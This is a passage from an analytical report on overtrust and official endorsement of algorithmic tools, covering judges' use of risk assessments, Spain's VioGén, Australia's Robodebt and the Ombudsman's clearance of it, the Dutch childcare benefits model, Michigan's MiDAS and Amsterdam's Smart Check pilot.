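Only 17% of the judges Pruss approached agreed to take part, and they were probably more interested in risk assessment than their colleagues, so the sample may understate how widely judges ignored the tool. Pruss also discloses regular involvement in campaigns against such technology. But the commission's figures support the main finding, and it had no obvious reason to make its own tool look useless. The study is weaker evidence of how judges would respond to a visible risk score, because this tool only suggested that they order more paperwork.

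The audit seems to have done little to make judges trust the tool. One judge cited the audit's finding about the high-risk category as a reason for concern, so publishing specific test results can make officials more cautious. The tool may have had more influence on people who never used it. Pruss argues that it satisfied the legislature's order and gave the false impression that the state had done something about mass incarceration. If so, legislators could overtrust the tool even though judges barely noticed it.

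### Judges who cite the score when it helps them

Esthappan (2024), in *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, found a more selective pattern. Esthappan interviewed 27 judges, 44% of those who handled pretrial hearings in four large urban US counties, and watched 50 hours of hearings in one of the counties. The hearings typically lasted about five minutes. All four courts used tools built with conventional statistics.

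Many judges doubted the scores but used them when they were short of time. One, whom Esthappan calls Judge Brown, said he wanted to know why a defendant had a high score and whether he agreed with it. He also said the score was most useful when he had just run into court and had no time to read the file. His opinion of the tool was presumably the same in both situations, but he checked the score much less when he was rushed.

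Judges also used scores to defend their decisions. Judge Hall admitted citing the risk assessment to justify releasing someone whom the victim wanted locked up. Most of the hearings Esthappan observed began with the judge announcing that the day's decisions would be "guided by a statistically validated risk assessment". When a score was politically inconvenient, judges said they were ruling "despite" it and gave other reasons. Judge Garcia dismissed a high score for a 62-year-old charged with possessing a tiny amount of crack, and detained a man with a low score who had carried a gun with an extended magazine.

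The opening announcement is the closest these judges came to citing a certificate. They used the tool's validation to make their decisions look well founded, but felt free to ignore its score minutes later. An endorsement can therefore protect a court from criticism without making its judges defer to the tool. Defendants and the public may think a tested tool determined the outcome, when the judge chose when to follow its score.

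Esthappan concludes that scores mainly help judges justify punitive decisions. The evidence for this conclusion is weaker, because Judge Hall's example involved leniency and the study did not systematically measure how the scores affected release. The interviews are still consistent with Albright's account of Kentucky, in which a recommendation protects a judge from blame.

### VioGén and the one-way override

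Spain's Interior Ministry launched VioGén in July 2007 to help police protect women from violence by current or former partners. By January 2025, officers had used it in the cases of more than 831,500 women and made over 7.1 million risk assessments, according to the Ministerio del Interior's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025), which sets out the current rules.

After a report of violence, an officer gathers information from the woman, the accused man, witnesses and documents, then fills in a questionnaire, marking each risk indicator yes, no or not known. The officer must finish the assessment before the woman leaves the police station. The software then rates the risk as low, medium, high or extreme. The police must carry out the protective measures for that level, and the result goes to the judge and prosecutor. Officers reassess active cases with a second form, within 72 hours if the risk is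 extreme, seven days if it is high and 30 days if it is medium.

Officers can raise the risk level but cannot lower it. They are supposed to raise it only in response to signs that the questionnaire's indicators do not reflect. Under a strict reading, an officer who thinks the software gave too little weight to a threat already on the form cannot raise the level for that reason.

The Eticas Foundation, which audits algorithms, reported in its 2022 external audit that officers left the automatic level unchanged in about 95% of cases. Eticas did not have the ministry's internal data, so it could not check the levels against what later happened to each woman. People close to the system have done much of the validation. The ministry published a book by González Álvarez, López Ossorio and Muñoz Rivas on the assessments, *La valoración policial del riesgo de violencia contra la mujer pareja*. A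 2016 validation study by López Ossorio and colleagues found that the questionnaire's accuracy was about 0.71 on the same measure that California used for COMPAS.

Morondo Taramundi writes that alarm spread in Spain when people learned that VioGén had rated many of the women killed as medium or low risk. Madrid's regional government has called for a thorough review of the system's questionnaires. It found that three of the last four women allegedly killed by partners or former partners in the region since October 2025 had a low rating.

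These deaths are a good reason to investigate, but they do not show how accurate the system is. Suppose police rate 80,000 women as low risk and 1,000 as high risk, and that men kill 1 in 10,000 of the first group and 1 in 500 of the second. Eight of the ten women killed will have been rated low risk, even though women rated high risk were 20 times as likely to be killed. Protection also prevents some killings of women rated high risk, which makes the ratings look less accurate than they were. Some victims are also unknown to the police. The Madrid government notes that only five of 13 women allegedly killed in Spain that year had previously filed a complaint.

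The ministry has since revised the system. The new platform, VioGén-2, began operating in October 2024, and the new protocol took effect at the start of July 2025, according to the Ministerio de Política Territorial y Memoria Democrática's *The new protocol adapts the operating procedure* (2025). The protocol removed the lowest level, "not appreciated", partly because some women with that label later suffered serious attacks. An officer could easily have read the label to mean a woman was safe. Officers can still only raise the level. The ministry's *Datos Estadísticos Sistema VioGén* (2025) puts cases assessed under the new protocol in a separate category, which should make it easier to compare them with older ones.

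### What a 95% acceptance rate can show

Officers who leave 95% of scores unchanged are not necessarily over-relying on the software, because the acceptance rate does not show how many of those scores were wrong.

Let *a* be the share of all scores that officers leave unchanged and *w* the share that are too low. Officers then change 1 − *a* of all scores. Even if every change corrects a score that was too low, officers still follow at least 1 − (1 − *a*)/*w* of the scores that are too low, or at least zero if that number is negative.

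| Share of scores that are too low | Smallest share of them that officers could have followed |
| --- | --- |
| 5% | 0% |
| 10% | 50% |
| 20% | 75% |
| 30% | 83% |

The largest possible share missed is 100% in every row, because officers might have raised only scores that were already right. If 5% of scores are too low, a 95% acceptance rate could mean that officers caught all of them or none. If 30% are too low, officers with that acceptance rate must be missing most of them.

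Finding *w* is difficult because a risk level is a probability. Some women rated low risk will be attacked again even if the rating was right, and some rated high risk will not, perhaps because the police protected them. Researchers would need to compare the rate of violence among many similar women and allow for the protection each received.

The rules also raise the acceptance rate, because an officer who thinks a level is too high has to accept it. Officers fill in the questionnaire themselves, so the level already reflects much of their own judgment. They can also redo it within 72 hours, before the final version goes to court. An officer who dislikes the first result could change a doubtful answer, and the final level would look as if the officer had simply accepted it. Esthappan cites research in which court staff adjusted the inputs to risk tools in this way.

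Judges can agree with a tool without using it. Some Pennsylvania judges order a presentence report in every trial case, so they appear to follow the tool whenever it prints "Additional Information", even when they have not looked at it. In a national survey that Esthappan cites, 79% of American judges said their decisions always or often matched a pretrial tool's recommendation, but many of them might have made the same decisions without it.

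### Why the responses differed

| | COMPAS in Wisconsin | Sentencing tool in Pennsylvania | VioGén in Spain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| State backing | Chosen by the corrections department, allowed by the top court | Required by state law | Required by the Interior Ministry |
| What the official sees | Three scores from 1 to 10 | "Additional Information" or "NA" | One of four risk levels |
| If the official does nothing | The score has no automatic effect | No report | The level and its measures apply |
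| Reported response | Effect on sentences unclear | Judges ignored it | About 95% left unchanged |

All three tools had state backing, so backing alone cannot determine how closely officials follow a tool. Override rules probably best explain the gap between Pennsylvania and Spain. A Pennsylvania judge has to act to follow the tool, while in Spain the tool's score stands unless an officer changes it, which the rules allow in only one direction.

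Time pressure could reinforce this difference. Judges in Esthappan's study relied on scores when they were in a hurry, because that was quicker than reading the file. In Pennsylvania, following the tool was slower, since a presentence report can take 60 days or longer and the defendant may spend that time in jail. In Spain, an officer who accepts VioGén's risk level doesn't have to justify a higher one, and the police avoid the extra work a higher level requires. A heavy caseload should therefore increase reliance only where following the tool is the easier choice.

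Fear of blame is harder to assess. A Spanish officer who leaves a woman's risk score at low and later learns of her death has much more to fear than one who raised the score unnecessarily. If fear of blame only pushed officers to raise scores, they would raise many more than they do. They may feel that the official score protects them, lack the staff to provide more protection, or agree with most of the scores. The acceptance rate is compatible with all three explanations.

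These explanations remain tentative, because the places differ in many ways and no study varied one factor while holding the others constant. They suggest that a certificate's effect would depend on the rules and practices around the tool. In Pennsylvania, a certificate would have covered a recommendation that many judges did not know how to find. In Spain, officers rarely raise the risk score, which is the only correction the rules allow, and a certificate might lead them to do so even less often.

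## Robodebt and the Ombudsman's report that cleared it

Spanish police officers handle every case that VioGén scores, but Australia's Robodebt scheme removed officials from most cases, so the people best placed to catch its mistakes were senior public servants, ministers and watchdogs. In April 2017 one watchdog, the Commonwealth Ombudsman, published a report that accepted the scheme's debts as accurate on the information available. The government kept raising unlawful debts for more than two years afterwards. The report was an official endorsement, not a certificate, but it is an unusually well-documented case of shielding because two later inquiries obtained the officials' emails.

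### How income averaging created debts

Robodebt is the popular name for the Department of Human Services' Online Compliance Intervention. It applied a fixed rule and used no AI. Australians on benefits report their earnings every fortnight, and their payment depends on what they earned in that fortnight. Employers report pay to the tax office as a total for a longer period, usually a year. The scheme compared the two sets of figures and asked people to explain any discrepancy. If someone did not reply, or left gaps, the system used income averaging, which meant spreading the tax office's total evenly over the recorded period of employment and treating the result as real fortnightly earnings.

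Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, A$26,000 in total, and claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights of the year. They correctly report no earnings while out of work, but the tax record shows the job as lasting all year. The system divides A$26,000 by 26 and treats them as earning A$1,000 every fortnight. They now appear to have hidden A$13,000 of income, so the system treats benefits they were entitled to as a debt. At first, it also added a 10% recovery fee if the person had not responded.

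Some people were given debts because they answered honestly. The Ombudsman's report, *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* (Glenn, 2017), describes a casual security guard who confirmed the tax office's figure online because it was the correct total for the year. The system averaged it and billed him A$3,777. After he asked for a reassessment and gave more detail, the debt fell to zero.

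Human Services had used averaging for years, by its own account as a last resort. Its data matching found roughly 300,000 discrepancies a year, and staff investigated about 20,000 of the riskiest. They could use legal powers to get pay records directly from employers. Under the new scheme, the department planned 783,000 reviews in 2016–17, nearly 40 times the number it had investigated each year. It also stopped asking employers for records. Recipients had to find the evidence themselves, even for work done six years earlier, although the tax office requires people with simple affairs to keep records for only two years.

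### From the pause to the end of the scheme

After heavy public criticism, the department paused the scheme in January 2017, according to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026). The Ombudsman reported in April, and the scheme then resumed. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers, advised that aspects of averaging did not comply with social security law. The department stopped the practice soon afterwards. The government later cancelled every debt based on averaging and promised to repay what it had collected.

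Robodebt had more than 500,000 victims, according to Prime Minister Anthony Albanese in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. The New Daily's *'Gross betrayal'* (2023) reports that the scheme wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, about A$2,000 each, and gives a minister's figure of 433,000 victims. The counts probably differ because some people received a debt notice but never paid. The Royal Commission recorded that the families of two people who died by suicide had identified the scheme as a factor.

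### How the Ombudsman came to clear it

In December 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, advised that the law did not support calculating debts from averaged annual income. The Royal Commission found that the proposal a Cabinet committee approved in March 2015 did not disclose the averaging or the legal problem.

Richard Glenn, the acting Ombudsman, opened his investigation in January 2017 after a surge of complaints. The day before his staff first met Social Services, an official there emailed the 2014 advice to senior colleagues as background. The Royal Commission found that Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary, did not mention the advice at the meeting. Wilson asked for new advice on whether averaging was lawful as a "last resort". A departmental lawyer replied that it was, but warned that the answer was general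 and did not consider which data the department was using or for what period. The lawyer vaguely remembered being asked to find a legal basis for the practice.

On 19 February the Ombudsman's office asked for any legal advice on averaging, past or present. Social Services' own lawyers said the request covered the 2014 advice. Four days later Wilson approved a reply that included only the new advice. But the Ombudsman's staff already had a 2015 ministerial brief that said the scheme would need a change in the law, and they asked to see the advice behind it. On 1 March the department sent both pieces of advice. It said Human Services had adjusted the scheme to meet the earlier concerns, so new legislation was no longer needed. The Royal Commission found this explanation false.

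Glenn therefore had the 2014 advice almost six weeks before he published his report, although it came with a misleading explanation. InDaily's *Dept kept documents about robodebt legality from Ombudsman inquiry* (2023) reports that he told the Royal Commission he still had doubts and should have referred the department to a tribunal. His office had raised questions about legality in a draft but removed them from the final version. The Canberra Times reports that the Royal Commission thought the doubts should have been obvious to him, and that by not seeking outside legal advice he failed to "confront a fundamental issue in the investigation". According to Australia's Senate Legal and Constitutional Affairs Legislation Committee, his office also had the power to compel the departments to hand over documents but only ever asked for them.

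Human Services also tried to influence the wording. When the Ombudsman's office sent it an outline for comment on 30 January, one official told colleagues that they had a chance to "effectively co-write the report". The official explained that the Ombudsman's staff were short of time and could copy and paste whatever the department suggested. Another official wanted to "take out problem areas", particularly the sections on accuracy and fairness. Investigators often let an agency correct factual mistakes in a draft, but these officials hoped to change much more. Their emails do not show how much of their wording Glenn used, and he published many criticisms that they would have preferred to leave out.

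### A conditional finding of accuracy

The published report strongly criticised how the department had run the scheme. Glenn found that its letters were unclear and left out the compliance helpline's number, that staff lacked training, and that better planning could have prevented many of the problems. He made eight recommendations. Linda Burney, the opposition's human services spokesperson, called the report "damning" (Pro Bono Australia, 2017).

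However, Glenn was satisfied that the debts were "accurate, based on the information which is available to DHS", the Department of Human Services. That condition removes most of the finding's value, because if the department has only a yearly total, A$1,000 a fortnight counts as "accurate" for the person in the example above, even though they owe nothing.

In Glenn's own case studies, five people's debts fell by 93% after reassessment, from a total of A$16,211 to A$1,210. These people had complained, so their debts were probably overstated by more than average. Glenn asked Human Services whether it had estimated how many debts were too high or too low. It had not, and he suggested that it test a sizeable sample. The Ombudsman had in effect endorsed the system's accuracy without anyone knowing its error rate.

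Glenn also objected to critics who said the scheme had a 20% error rate. That figure was the share of people who had no debt once they had explained the discrepancy, and it was about the same under the old manual process. He was right that an explained discrepancy is not a wrong debt. But the figure gave little reassurance, because it left out people who owed much less than they were billed and people who never replied.

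Accounts of what the Ombudsman concluded about the law differ. The National Anti-Corruption Commission says he found that the scheme operated consistently with legislative and policy requirements. The Royal Commission focused more on what he left out, saying in a passage quoted by The Canberra Times that his vague wording and failure to comment on the scheme's legality had lent it a "veneer of legitimacy". Readers could easily take his silence for approval, since a watchdog that had examined averaging would presumably have said so if it were illegal.

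### How officials and ministers used the report

Renée Leon took over as head of Human Services in October 2017. According to her introductory brief, the Ombudsman had found the system "could accurately calculate debts". The brief described this as reassurance that the calculations matched the old manual process, but left out Glenn's condition that the department needed complete information. Leon later said that nothing she saw at the time made her doubt the scheme was lawful.

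A few months later Leon heard about a man whose debt, from an earlier manual version of the scheme, had fallen from A$9,342 to A$551 after a tribunal ruling. She asked, "Did we make an error?" Annette Musolino, the department's chief lawyer, said it had not, and that averaging was defensible and reasonable. Musolino supported this by noting that the Ombudsman had considered averaging and had not concluded that it was improper or unlawful. Leon could not have known from this answer that the Ombudsman's staff had drafted questions about legality and then dropped them.

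The government at the time used the Ombudsman's final report to defend keeping the scheme, according to The New Daily (2023). The Royal Commission judged that the report had become a "shield against criticism" and done "more harm than good".

Glenn's successor, Michael Manthorpe, published a follow-up in April 2019, five months before the Solicitor-General's advice. He welcomed "significant progress" on the eight recommendations (Commonwealth Ombudsman, 2019). Manthorpe had examined whether the departments had made the system more usable, transparent and fair, as the first report had recommended. Because that report had not questioned the legality of averaging, the departments could make significant progress on its recommendations while still raising unlawful debts.

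### Overtrust or concealment

In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that two of the six people it had investigated had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. It found that Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman by leaving out the 2014 advice and then approving an explanation she knew was misleading. It also found that Mark Withnell, a manager at Human Services, had intentionally misled Social Services officials in 2015 while they were preparing the proposal for Cabinet. The commission referred neither of them to prosecutors because there was too little admissible evidence to prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt.

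It cleared the other four: Musolino, Catherine Halbert of Social Services, Leon's predecessor Kathryn Campbell, and Scott Morrison, who was social services minister in early 2015 and later prime minister. The Royal Commission had made serious findings against all four, including that Halbert too had knowingly misled the Ombudsman.

Officials who know about a legal problem and hide it are not trusting the system too much. If they later cite a watchdog's approval, they are using it to protect themselves or their department. An outsider would see only that the department stopped asking questions after the Ombudsman reported, and could easily mistake this for overtrust.

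Other officials seem to have believed that averaging was lawful. The National Anti-Corruption Commission accepted that Musolino's advice to Leon reflected the legal division's view, and Musolino said she had no interest in misrepresenting anything. But the Ombudsman's report cannot be the main source of this belief. A month before Glenn published it, the tribunal member Terry Carney ruled that averaged income was not enough to prove a debt. A lawyer at Human Services recommended accepting the ruling in that case, and the department kept averaging. By 19 April, officials had counted ten debts under the scheme that the tribunal had set aside, and one official had warned that letting such a decision stand would "open up Pandora's box".

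After the Ombudsman's report was published, officials could cite it against critics. In July 2017 the barrister Peter Hanks argued in a public lecture that the scheme might contradict social security law, and criticised the Ombudsman for not asking whether it did. Human Services had registered nine staff for the conference where he spoke. Musolino sent Campbell a summary, and Campbell wrote on it, "Noted Thanks". The report may have made it easier for the department to ignore Hanks, but the department had responded to the tribunal in much the same way without it.

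Ministers could have asked for the legal advice themselves. The Royal Commission found that Christian Porter, the social services minister when Glenn began investigating, "could not rationally have been satisfied" that the scheme was legal, and should at least have told his department to produce any advice it had. According to AAP, Morrison says he relied on departmental advice that turned out to be wrong. He helped approve the scheme two years before the Ombudsman's report, so the report's endorsement cannot explain his decision.

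There is no evidence that the report made front-line staff less careful. The system had already replaced caseworkers' review of most debts, so the report could not have weakened it. Where staff did step in, they could be careless even without the report's clearance. One woman in Glenn's report, Ms H, left a job in November 2010, but her tax record showed her working there all year. She gave the department bank statements and her employment contract. In November 2016 a compliance officer still decided that she had worked the whole year, and a debt collector demanded A$5,874. Her debt was eventually reduced to zero. The officer may have deferred to the tax record, been overworked or lacked training, but the report can't have influenced the decision, because the Ombudsman had not yet begun to investigate.

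The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the agency consult front-line staff properly when designing programmes and set up better ways to act on their feedback. This suggests the commission was more worried about managers failing to listen to staff than about staff trusting the scheme too much.

### Whether the scheme would have resumed anyway

The scheme would probably have resumed even if the Ombudsman had never investigated, because the department had strong financial and political reasons to restart it. The department had paused it to improve how it worked, not to settle whether it was legal, and hired the consultancy PwC to help. While Glenn was still investigating, a senior official told colleagues their position was that there was "nothing wrong with it as designed". Officials had at one point estimated that their compliance measures would save about A$8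 billion, and by October 2017 the minister had agreed to expand those measures again.

The outcome could have been very different if Glenn had published his doubts or sent the legal question to the tribunal. The Solicitor-General's advice in 2019 ended the scheme quickly, which suggests that the government would not continue it against a sufficiently authoritative legal opinion. An Ombudsman's opinion carries less weight than the Solicitor-General's, and by late 2019 the government also faced a case in the Federal Court, so a critical report in 2017 might not have been enough. Still, the Royal Commission considered the investigation "one of the best opportunities" to end the scheme. The main effect of the clearance, compared with no report at all, was to give officials a useful argument. An accurate report might have spared victims more than two years of the scheme.

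The missed opportunity mattered more because the other checks were weak. AUSPUBLAW's *Beyond 'quiet criticism'* (2023) points out that courts could act only once somebody brought a case, whereas the Ombudsman could start an investigation on its own initiative. The tribunal ruled against averaging, but it did not publish its first-tier decisions, so few people outside the department knew about them.

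The government responded with a bill that would require public servants to help the Ombudsman and let the Ombudsman's staff search an agency's records directly, including remotely. The National Anti-Corruption Commission says the Royal Commission's recommendations on how agencies respond to the Ombudsman are now in force. These powers should make it much harder to withhold a document like the 2014 advice, but they would not have stopped Glenn's office from removing its own doubts from the report after the advice arrived.

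## Fraud detection in the Netherlands and Michigan

The officials behind Robodebt could cite a watchdog's report, but two other benefit systems did serious harm in the same decade with much less official approval, or none. In the Netherlands, officials used a machine learning model to choose which benefit claims to check, and a harsh legal rule turned small mistakes into large debts. Michigan used software called MiDAS to accuse tens of thousands of unemployed people of fraud, usually without any official looking at the case. Amsterdam later tried a welfare model on real applications and dropped it when the results were poor.

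### How the Dutch model picked claims

Toeslagen, then the benefits office of the Dutch tax authority, pays childcare and housing benefits in advance and works out the final entitlement later. From April 2013 to November 2019, it ran a risk classification model every month to decide which new claims and changes staff should check before payment.

According to the Dutch finance ministry (Ministerie van Financiën, 2021), staff trained the model on thousands of claims that officials had already judged correct or incorrect. The model used indicators such as income, benefit debts and the distance between a family's home and its childcare provider to give each claim a score from 0 to 1, and the average score was 0.05. Staff checked the claims with the highest scores, and the number they checked depended on how many staff were available.

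One indicator was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Dual nationals counted as Dutch. Applicants without Dutch nationality got a higher risk score, although this could not trigger a check by itself. The ministry says it included the indicator because a criminal group had recently claimed benefits in the names of people it brought over from Bulgaria, and because staff believed that foreign applicants made more mistakes. Toeslagen removed the indicator from the childcare model in October 2018, but only because it had stopped predicting errors.

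In July 2020, the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) objected on other grounds, concluding in *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag* that this use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory. The Ministerie van Financiën (2022) later disclosed that a second indicator, the age of a person's citizen number, was also linked to nationality. Toeslagen had used it to tell how long someone had been in the country.

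Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) describes discrimination as central to the model's design from the start. According to figures published by Equinet, a network of European equality bodies, the odds that the model would select someone of foreign descent in 2014 were more than eight times the odds for other people.

Removing nationality would probably not have solved this. Toeslagen ran a separate check that selected unusually large benefit claims, and the odds ratio there was still 5.6. Low-income families get the largest childcare benefits, so even a rule based on claim size could mainly affect lower-income groups.

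### What the reviewers could see

Staff made every decision about a selected claim, so the Dutch system had a human in the loop. But the staff did not know the claim's risk score or why the model had selected it. They checked the claim against the legal requirements and asked the applicant for evidence.

Hiding the score prevents reviewers from deferring to it. But without the reason for a high score, reviewers had to search the whole claim for something wrong and could not tell the family what the problem was. A reviewer who knew that a claim had scored highly because of a long trip to the nursery could have settled the matter with one phone call. Toeslagen later tested a replacement model in which reviewers knew the reason and passed it on to the applicant.

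The model selected nearly 93,000 claims for review, about 67,000 for housing benefit and 26,000 for childcare. The reviewers did not assume that every selected claim was wrong. They lowered or stopped the benefit in 60% to 70% of cases, and the Ministerie van Financiën (2023) reports that they raised it in almost 6,000. But a lower benefit does not prove that the claim was wrong. The ministry admits that Toeslagen wrongly cut benefits when people did not send documents, or when it failed to record the documents properly.

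Toeslagen later examined whether its staff had treated these applicants more harshly than others. *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024) compared 1,200 claims that the model had picked with 1,200 that other checks had picked. The housing comparison was unsuitable because many of the people in it had just been through another check. The childcare comparison used claims selected for their size.

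| Childcare claims in the sample | Picked by the model | Picked for their size |
|---|---|---|
| Claims examined | 600 | 600 |
| Staff asked for evidence | 448 | 499 |
| No complete reply | 221 | 197 |
| Staff sent a reminder | 71 | 14 |

Staff sent reminders to 32% of the people in the model group who had not fully replied, and to 7% in the other group. They also phoned people more often about claims the model had picked. The study found no sign that selection by the model led to harsher treatment.

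This is useful evidence against the idea that the model itself made reviewers careless, but both groups consisted of claims that Toeslagen considered high risk. If reviewers became suspicious of any claim they were sent, both groups would have been affected equally and the comparison would not reveal it. Toeslagen also checked some randomly chosen claims over the years, which would have made a better comparison if reviewers did not know which ones they were. The study looked only at procedure, not at whether the decisions were right, so it cannot be used to calculate reviewers' over-reliance.

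### Training the model on its own results

The reviewers' decisions went back into the model as new examples of correct and incorrect claims, so the model's accuracy depended on those decisions being reliable. According to the Ministerie van Financiën (2021), reviewers could mark a whole claim as unjustified because a parent had failed to pay a small part of their own contribution. The model could then learn to flag similar parents.

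A certifier who tested the model against these records would have measured how well it predicted Toeslagen's decisions, including the unreasonable ones. If most selected claims ended in a correction, the model would have appeared to be good at finding incorrect claims, and the certifier might have been impressed.

Some officials did see the scores. Toeslagen added them to files on suspected organised fraud, although it had built the model to find claims likely to contain errors. In December 2021 the ministry told parliament that Toeslagen had not used the model in these fraud investigations. It corrected this four months later. The consultancy PwC then found three preliminary inquiries in which the scores were part of Toeslagen's reason for opening a full investigation. In another investigation, opened partly because of the scores, officials examined 41 people and stopped at least one benefit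 for 15 of them.

Toeslagen also joined projects in which several public bodies investigated addresses together, and it put forward 56 addresses only because of the risk score. This looks more like overtrust than anything the ordinary reviewers did. Officials who treated the score as a sign of fraud read too much into it, because a parent who fills in a form badly may get a high score without being dishonest. They did this without any certification that the model was reliable.

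### The rule behind the large debts

Most of the financial damage came after selection, from the "all or nothing" rule. Parents who could not prove they had paid all their childcare costs for a year lost their right to the benefit for the whole year and had to repay everything they had received. In one widely reported case, a parent who could not account for €190 had to repay thousands.

Suppose a family's childcare costs €10,000 a year, and the state pays €8,000 of that. The parents can prove that they paid €1,800 of their €2,000 share. A proportionate rule might reduce their benefit by 2%, or €160, because they have accounted for 98% of the cost. Under the strict rule, they had to repay the full €8,000. A reviewer could check every document, get every figure right and still produce that debt.

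Debts could reach tens of thousands of euros when Toeslagen reclaimed several years of benefits. It also refused personal payment plans to people whose debts it blamed on intent or gross negligence. The ministry concedes that officials often applied this label with too little evidence, or too quickly once a debt passed a certain amount. Some families could be left with less than the minimum they needed to live on.

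The model did not cause the whole childcare benefits scandal. Many victims came to Toeslagen's attention in other ways, including investigations of everyone who used a particular childcare provider. Of the more than 80,000 people whose claims the model selected, about 5,500, or 7%, are also recognised victims of the scandal. This is not the model's error rate, because most of the selected claims were for housing benefit and the compensation scheme was set up for childcare.

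### What the courts approved

The top court for these disputes, the administrative law division of the Council of State (Raad van State), gave the strict rule official endorsement by accepting it from 2011 until October 2019. The division later reviewed its own conduct in *Lessen uit de kinderopvangtoeslagzaken* (2021). It concluded that it should have changed course earlier, and apologised.

The first cases had made the rule look reasonable. In one, the parents could account for only €1,600 of the €60,000 they had received. The judges also gave weight to parliament's refusal to add a hardship clause and to the political pressure for tougher action on fraud. Later cases involved smaller and smaller shortfalls, but the judges kept the rule and softened it only slightly.

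The Council of State had heard the objections. Judges in Rotterdam were already reducing debts in proportion to the shortfall and explained why in a letter, which judges from both courts discussed in February 2014. The Council of State never answered the letter. The legal scholar Besselink goes further than the Council's own review and argues that the law never supported the Council's reading.

Some officials inside Toeslagen had doubts too, and by 2013 they had concluded that cancelling a year's benefit over a tiny shortfall was disproportionate. The office's leadership agreed. Talks with the social affairs ministry followed, but the plan to change the practice was never carried out. Toeslagen kept applying the rule strictly until October 2019, when the court abandoned it.

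Toeslagen adopted the strict practice before the court ruled on it, so the court did not cause it. But the timing suggests that the rulings helped the practice continue, much as the Ombudsman's report helped Robodebt continue. An official who thought a debt was unfair would have had trouble arguing that it was unlawful when the country's highest administrative court had approved hundreds like it.

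These rulings covered what parents owed. They did not approve the model or how it selected people, so they are evidence of shielding by a court but not of overtrust in an endorsed AI system.

The closest thing to an endorsement of the model came from the deputy national ombudsman, who questioned the nationality indicator in 2013. After Toeslagen explained it, the deputy ombudsman said the risk rules were not discriminatory in design but could be in practice. That warning should have prompted a test of who the model was selecting, but the ministry says nobody properly examined the overall results until late 2019. Toeslagen kept the indicator for another five years after the opinion. There is no sign that reviewers knew about the opinion or that it made them less careful.

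Other checks came late or relied on incomplete information. In July 2017 the tax authority told the data protection authority that nationality was not a criterion for extra checks on these applicants. Toeslagen's director admitted in April 2019 that this answer was incomplete. Toeslagen did not adopt the model's data protection assessment until March 2021, 16 months after it last used the model. In its apology to parents, the Ministerie van Financiën (2020) blamed biased fraud-hunting, harsh rules, a lack of humanity at Toeslagen and political pressure.

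### How MiDAS found fraud

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, in October 2013. The system applied rules written by programmers and compared claimants' reports with records from employers and other sources. When the two conflicted, MiDAS could stop payments, open a case and send the claimant a questionnaire.

In *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), a federal appeals court described how a mismatch became an accusation of fraud. The court had to accept the allegations of the claimants who sued as true at that stage. If someone did not answer a questionnaire within ten days, the system automatically recorded fraud. Many questionnaires went to online accounts that people had stopped checking once their benefits ended. The software also averaged a worker's earnings over a longer period, as Robodebt did.

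Fraud requires intent to deceive, which a conflict between two records can't prove. The employer may have made a mistake, or the claimant may have misunderstood a question. Even so, people faced penalties of up to four times the disputed amount, and the state could take the money from their wages or tax refunds.

Bridge Michigan describes MiDAS as designed to operate without human oversight. When the software decided a case alone, there was no reviewer for automation bias to affect. The agency's managers may have overtrusted the software when they let it make these decisions, or they may have cared more about speed and cost than about accuracy.

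### The error rate

MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases as fraud between late 2013 and mid-2015, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). When the agency reviewed 22,427 cases that the software had decided, it found that 93% did not involve fraud. Some of the people in those cases may still have been overpaid, but the review shows that the agency had no good grounds for calling them fraudsters.

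A fuller review in 2017 separated the cases by whether staff had taken any part in them.

| How the agency reached the fraud finding | Cases | Share that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Some staff involvement | 22,589 | 44% |

The figures don't show that human review halved the error rate, because staff may have handled different kinds of cases, and "some involvement" could mean very little. The 44% figure is also hard to interpret as a measure of over-reliance, because even fairly careful reviewers will accuse many innocent people when most flags are false. Suppose staff received 100 flags, of which 85 were wrong. If they confirmed all 15 correct flags and 12 of the wrong ones, 44% of their findings would be wrong, even though they had caught 86% of the software's mistakes.

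No outside body is known to have certified or approved MiDAS's fraud findings before these events. Michigan agreed to reforms in 2017 and later awarded Deloitte a $78 million contract to replace the system.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried to avoid these failures with Smart Check, a model for deciding which new welfare applications needed further investigation. MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw published a joint investigation of the project in 2025. The city chose a type of model that people could inspect and limited it to 15 characteristics, such as a person's assets and earlier benefit claims. It left out nationality and gender.

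The city tested the model for bias before using it. The first version wrongly flagged applicants with a migration background more often than other applicants, so the developers reweighted the cases in the training data, which reduced the gap. Outside consultants and academics reviewed the work. The city also consulted a council that represents welfare recipients, and its members strongly opposed the project.

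Amsterdam then ran the model on real applications in 2023. The model was biased again, this time being more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. It was also no better than caseworkers at choosing whom to investigate. The city ended the project that year.

A certificate based on the early bias tests would have missed both the new pattern of bias and the model's failure to improve on caseworkers. The pilot was more informative because it tested the model on new applicants and compared it with the caseworkers it was supposed to improve on. A short pilot produces few wrong flags in each group, so the new bias may partly have been chance, but the lack of any improvement was reason enough to stop.

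Amsterdam probably also found it easier to stop because its system was still a pilot. Toeslagen and Michigan's agency already depended on their systems when the problems emerged, and their officials would have had to explain past decisions as well as cancel future ones. Opposition from a council of welfare recipients gave Amsterdam's politicians another reason to cancel the pilot. Such models remain disputed, and NL Times reported in May 2026 that a commission had urged a halt to data-driven fraud profiling because of the risk of discrimination.

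### Why checking failed without a certificate

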